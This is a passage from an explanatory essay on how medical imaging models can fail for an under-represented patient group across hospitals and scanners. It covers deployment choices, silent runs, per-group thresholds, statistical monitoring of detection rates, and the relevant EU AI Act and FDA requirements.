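None of these penalties would remove the scanner shortcut. In the training data, using brightness classifies only one more group 2 patient correctly than using texture, so a penalty on group averages is nearly the same for both, and if group 1's error is lower, it slightly favours brightness. To detect the failure at hospital B, the penalty would have to treat that hospital's group 2 patients as a separate group, and only five of them are ill.

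### Whether large pretrained models have solved the problem

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. FOND used an 18-layer network and BoDA a 50-layer one, both pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model pretrained on much broader data may already recognize a giraffe in a sketch, even if the developer's own data show giraffes only in photographs. Kaai left this possibility to future research.

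Later results on PACS suggest that, for everyday objects, it matters which domain a class is seen in. *FedSDAF* (2025) trained an adapter, a small trainable module added to a larger model, on paintings alone. The adapter then classified sketches with 97.07% accuracy, while an adapter trained on sketches scored 94.94%. Seeing a class in only one domain is apparently not an obstacle in itself.

But in that test, unlike in FOND's, all seven classes came from paintings, so the adapter couldn't use the painted style as a shortcut for identifying the class. The same is true of research on *single-domain generalization*, which trains on one domain and often generates images in other styles. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, assumes the same set of classes in every domain. With domain-linked classes, some classes come from paintings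 and others from photographs, so a model can use style to help predict the class. A fair test would repeat FOND's two settings with a large pretrained model.

It is also unclear how much of the progress on these benchmarks comes from better training methods and how much from pretraining, a question that *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) raises. The answer matters more for medical scans than for pictures of giraffes, because the web has many giraffe pictures in every style but may hold few scans of a rare disease in group 2, and fewer still from the type of scanner at hospital D. In the retinal benchmark described earlier, more accurate models tended to have wider gaps between groups, so a larger model will not necessarily be fairer.

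A developer with a large pretrained model should still try it, starting with a simple classifier on its fixed features. If the model detects the disease well on scanners with no training examples of it, the missing examples may matter less than one would expect from the counts. Checking this requires data from patients with the disease on those scanners, which the developer doesn't have if only one hospital recorded the disease.

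## Deciding where the system may be used, and monitoring it

Hospital D wants to use the model, but the developer hasn't been able to test it on enough ill group 2 patients outside hospital A. Most developers with similar gaps in their data will be in the same position, and they still have to decide where to release the model and for whom.

### What each choice costs group 2

In this example, hospital D scans 600 patients a month, 550 from group 1 and 50 from group 2, and 10% of each group is ill. Its doctors currently catch 70% of ill patients in each group. The developer expects the model to catch 90% in group 1. In group 2, it will also catch 90% if it learned the texture of diseased tissue, but only 30% if it depends largely on hospital A's contrast.

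| Choice | Group 1's ill patients caught | Group 2's, if the model works for them | Group 2's, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model for everyone | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Delay for everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Use it for group 1 only | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Use it for everyone, and have doctors read group 2's scans too | 90% | 97% | 79% |

Delaying the model for everyone treats the groups equally, but only by levelling down. Over a year, it would leave 132 more of group 1's 660 ill patients undiagnosed without helping anyone in group 2. However, a shared delay keeps up the pressure to finish testing group 2, which may otherwise fade once the model serves 92% of the hospital's patients.

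Using the model only for group 1 protects group 2 if the model would fail for them, but if it would have worked, they lose 12 diagnoses a year. If the hospital includes group 2 and the model fails for them, they lose 24. On these figures, including group 2 is the better choice only if the chance that the model works for them is above two thirds, and the data from hospitals A, B and C give the developer little basis for estimating that chance. Exclusion by race may also be unlawful discrimination, and it requires the hospital to know every patient's group.

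The developer could instead restrict the model by location, for example by allowing its use only at hospital A, where held-out patients from both groups are available for testing. Everyone at hospital D would then go without it.

In the last row of the table, a patient counts as caught if either the doctor or the model flags them, and the figures are calculated as if the two miss patients independently. This combination looks best for group 2, but the false alarms from both also add up, and doctors who come to trust the model may read less carefully.

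Having a person review only the cases with scores near the threshold, as many systems do, would not protect group 2 from the scanner shortcut. If the model relies on bright tissue and an ill patient's scan shows none, the score will be far below the threshold and no doctor will see the case. The hospital should have a doctor read every scan from an untested cell, which here means 50 scans a month. If the extra reading creates a queue, patients in group 2 will wait longer.

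In a *silent run*, the model scores real patients but nobody acts on its scores. For hospital D, I would use the model for group 1 and let doctors keep reading group 2's scans as they do now. I would also run the model silently on group 2's scans and set a fixed date to review the results. Without a silent run, an exclusion could last indefinitely because it would produce no evidence about the excluded group.

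### What local data make possible

After a year of silent running, hospital D would have about 60 ill patients from group 2, enough to estimate that group's true positive rate to within roughly 10 percentage points.

This works only if the hospital finds the ill patients whom its doctors missed. Of the 60 ill patients, the doctors would catch 42. If the model flagged 38 of those 42, it would appear to flag 90% of ill patients. But it could have flagged anywhere from none to all of the other 18, so the real figure could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. The hospital therefore needs to give a more reliable test to a random sample of patients whom neither the doctors nor the model flagged, or follow them up later.

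The developer can also use local data to retrain the model or adjust its threshold, but must then test the result on different patients. Even without labels, the first month's 50 scans from group 2 may be enough to show that the scanner produces a different contrast or that the model's scores are unusually low. They can't show how many ill patients the model misses, unless the developer assumes that ill and healthy patients each look the same as they did at the source hospitals.

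### When disease rates change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what follows from that assumption, which is the label shift described earlier:

$$P_{\text{new}}(X\mid Y,G)=P_{\text{old}}(X\mid Y,G).$$

The disease rate can change by a different amount in each group. As before, equal opportunity and equalized odds hold after the change, but demographic parity can fail. So can *predictive parity*, which requires flags to be correct equally often in each group. Suppose the model catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy in both groups at hospital D. If 10% of each group is ill, 64% of the flags in each group are correct. If the disease then becomes twice as common in group 2, 80% of that group's flags are correct. An alarm based on demographic parity or predictive parity would therefore lead the developer to look for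 a fault in the model, even though the model hasn't changed.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the groups' disease rates change in a particular proportion. When the model is equally accurate for both groups, the two rates must change by the same number of percentage points.

In their simulated data, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 however much the disease rates changed, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to over 0.2. Their proposed correction estimates each group's new disease rate from unlabelled data and then resets the thresholds. In one test, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but it lowered accuracy by about 2% and raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. A hospital that cares about missed diagnoses should not accept a larger equalized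 odds gap to get a smaller demographic parity gap.

The experiments use data built to satisfy the assumption, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often the assumption holds in real hospitals. A new scanner violates it, and so does a screening campaign that brings in milder cases, even though the main visible change would be in the disease rate.

The correction can then do harm. With the true and false positive rates from hospital A, one simple way to estimate the disease rate at hospital D is

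$$\text{disease rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose the real disease rate in group 2 is 10%, but hospital D's scanner has cut the true positive rate from 80% to 30%. The model flags 7.5% of the group, and the formula gives a disease rate of $(0.075-0.05)/0.75\approx3.3\%$. The developer would conclude that the disease is rare in group 2 when the model is actually missing most cases. Correcting the scores for that low rate would make the problem worse by lowering them too far. A patient's score of 60%, based on hospital A's disease rate of 20%, would drop to 17%, whereas using the real rate would give 40%.

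Unlabelled data are therefore suited to monitoring changes over time at a hospital that has already tested the model on group 2, but they can't replace that first test.

### Separate thresholds for each group

If a silent run shows that the model catches too few ill patients in group 2, the developer can lower the threshold for that group. This works when hospital D's scanner has lowered the whole group's scores but left the patients' ranking intact. If the model's scores no longer separate group 2's ill patients from its healthy ones, a lower threshold flags more people at random.

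Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested threshold adjustment in eight settings, including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. The study calls these settings "domains", but they are fields of application. Each model was trained and tested on data from the same source, so the results don't show whether adjusted thresholds work on data from a new source.

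An off-the-shelf tool chose thresholds for each group to bring the groups' shares of positive predictions closer together. The outcome depended on the size of the initial gap.

| Demographic parity gap at the start | Combinations of model and setting | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Four of the five failures in the top row came from tiny groups. One test set, from the COMPAS reoffending data, had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups this small determined the measured gap. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, the adjustment narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, the tool had chosen thresholds on records that the model had fitted perfectly, which widened the gap from 0.235 to 0.363. Choosing them on held-out records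 instead reduced it to 0.007.

The evidence of harm in nearly fair models is limited. All four cases come from two lending datasets, and one of those datasets compares types of business. The risk is still plausible, because an adjustment to a tiny gap may mostly fit noise. The 14 cases with large gaps also overlap, because two of the eight settings use the same law school data.

Decisions can also get worse while the gap narrows. In consumer lending, before adjustment, one model predicted default for low-income borrowers 2.8 times as often as for high-income ones. After the adjustment the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%. Only 20% actually defaulted. Part of that rise came from the tool's different accuracy target, but Narla did not separate this effect from that of the fairness constraint.

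Ignoring groups smaller than 30 would rightly exclude hospital B's five ill patients. By the Wilson interval used earlier, a threshold that catches four of those five could catch anywhere from 38% to 96% of such patients in the long run. For a threshold that catches 48 of 60 ill patients from hospital D, the range is about 68% to 88%.

### How long a failure takes to notice

Once hospital D uses the model for group 2, a software update to the scanner or a change in who attends could still damage it. The following plan tracks each group separately:

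1. Before launch, set the lowest acceptable true positive rate and the highest acceptable false positive rate for each group, and name someone who can suspend the model.
2. Each month, record how many patients from each group had a scan, the share flagged and the average score. Note any change to the scanner or its software.
3. Give a reliable follow-up test to all of group 2's unflagged patients, or a random sample of them, and to a sample of group 1's.
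4. Update each group's running score, described below, whenever a test confirms that a patient is ill.
5. If the score raises an alarm, send that group's scans back to doctors while the developer investigates.

The plan fails without step 3. In a typical month, group 2 has five ill patients at hospital D, and a model with an 80% true positive rate flags four of them. If the hospital confirms the diagnosis only in flagged patients, it finds those four and records a true positive rate of 100%. It would record the same rate if the model flagged only one of the five. To find the fifth ill patient, the hospital has to check about 44 unflagged people.

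Suppose the true positive rate falls from $p_0=80\%$ to $p_1=70\%$. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a single test needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2\approx109$$

ill patients.

| True positive rate falls from 80% to | Ill patients needed | Group 1 (55 a month) | Group 2 (5 a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
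| 70% | 109 | 2 months | 22 months |
| 60% | 29 | 16 days | 6 months |
| 30% | 7 | 4 days | 6 weeks |

(The last row uses exact probabilities, because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers.)

Over those 22 months, the ten-point fall would cause the model to miss about 11 more ill patients in group 2. Detection would take longer if the hospital needs months to confirm who was ill. A change in the false positive rate can be detected sooner because there are more healthy patients than ill ones. Detecting a rise in group 2's false positive rate from 5% to 15% would take about 44 healthy patients, or one month of data.

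The calculation compares the current rate with a fixed standard of 80%. Comparing it with the rate measured at launch is harder. If the launch test had only 60 ill patients, the launch rate has a standard error of 5 points, and no amount of later data would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall. The plan therefore sets a fixed minimum in advance.

Running the same test every month would also raise the risk of a false alarm well above 5%. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) monitor deals with this by adding up small deviations over time. Narla's version tracks the demographic parity gap, adds any excess over 0.11 to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. In a simulation with 21 combinations of model and setting, it flagged nine almost immediately because threshold adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five more within eight steps of a simulated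 decline and never flagged the other seven. Narla fixed the size of each decline in advance and did not observe a real deployment.

Those settings would not suit group 2. The group has five ill patients a month, so if its real true positive rate is 80%, the measured rate will differ from that by 13 points on average through chance alone. If the hospital fed the monthly gap between the measured rate and 80% into Narla's monitor, it would get a false alarm about every four months.

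It is better to update the total after each ill patient. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of ill patients caught, the hospital adds $\ln(0.30/0.20)\approx0.41$ for each patient missed, subtracts $\ln(0.80/0.70)\approx0.13$ for each one caught, and never lets the total go below zero. With an alarm level of 2, the monitor would detect the fall after about ten months on average and raise a false alarm roughly every four years. With a level of 3, these times rise to about 16 months and roughly 13 years. I would choose the lower level for group 2, since a false alarm only means that doctors read 50 scans a month for a while.

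Several hospitals could combine their results to shorten the wait. Four hospitals like D would collect 109 ill group 2 patients in under six months. But if only one of the four had a faulty scanner, a ten-point fall at that hospital would lower the combined rate by just 2.5 points.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for *high-risk* systems. A diagnostic model is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, take appropriate measures against those biases, and identify relevant data gaps. The data must be sufficiently representative, including of the groups on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the geographical and other settings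 where the system will operate.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product laws, including medical device law.

Two provisions could weaken the duties for medical models. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection. In those cases, it may limit some requirements, including Article 10. A model already on the market when the duties begin can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Retraining a model to fix its errors in group 2 might count as a significant change, which would give its developer a reason not to retrain it.

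The Omnibus also moved the rules on sensitive data into a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may process data such as race to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The European Union extended this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but it did not require them to look for bias. According to the recitals, which explain the law's aims, the permission should be available before the high-risk duties begin so that developers can prepare.

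Article 4a's safeguards may complicate this work. Nobody may pass the sensitive data to other parties, so hospitals might have to do their own cell counts and share only the totals. The developer must also delete the data once the bias is corrected, but group-specific thresholds require each new patient's group for as long as the model is in use.

### What American guidance recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalizing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA guidance is not binding even when final, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it when they seek approval.

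The draft recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, according to the text that Innolitics reproduces. It also asks manufacturers to make sure, "as a starting point", that their validation data represent the intended patients, in a passage that MedTech Dive quotes. (Validation here means the final test of performance.)

The FDA's advice on sites is more specific than the European text. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) explains that validation data should come from different sites than the training data, and that manufacturers should plan in advance to analyse subgroups such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and clinical site.

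The FDA's separate guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. Under this guidance, a manufacturer can describe future changes to a model when it first applies for approval. The developer could use such a plan to specify how it would retrain the model on group 2 patients from hospital D and what test the new version must pass.

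### Which rules would expose the gap

Group 2 makes up 8.4% of the pooled training data. If it makes up a similar share of the intended patients, a developer could argue that the data are representative without mentioning that almost all of the group's ill patients came from one hospital.

| Rule | Could a pooled count satisfy it? | Would it expose group 2's gap? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: representative data | Yes | Not by itself |
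| EU: account for the setting of use | No | Perhaps, if the developer considers groups within each setting |
| EU: examine data for bias | Arguably | Yes, if the examination covers each hospital separately |
| EU: identify data gaps | Arguably | Yes, if the gap prevents compliance |
| US draft: validation data that represent the intended patients | Yes | No |
| US draft: validation at new sites | No | Yes, if those sites have enough ill group 2 patients |
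| US draft: results by subgroup | No, because it concerns performance | Only if the manufacturer combines group with site |

Article 10 makes the pooled argument easier by allowing data sets to meet the standard "at the level of a combination thereof". The duty to identify gaps covers only those that "prevent compliance with this Regulation". If the pooled data already count as representative, a developer could claim that hospital C's empty cells do not prevent compliance. A regulator could reasonably reply that the bias examination and the duty to consider the setting still require a breakdown by hospital. It will be unclear which reading prevails until authorities start to enforce the article.

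The American recommendation to validate at new sites is the most likely to catch a failure, because it tests the model itself. But reporting results by race and by site in separate tables can still hide a failure. In the earlier example, the model detected only 40% of ill group 2 patients at hospital B, but the overall rate was 79%. If the model detects 80% of ill group 1 patients at every hospital, a table by hospital also hides the failure, because each hospital's overall rate rounds to 80%. Only a table that combines group and hospital shows the 40% rate and the lack of any ill group 2 patients to test at hospital C.
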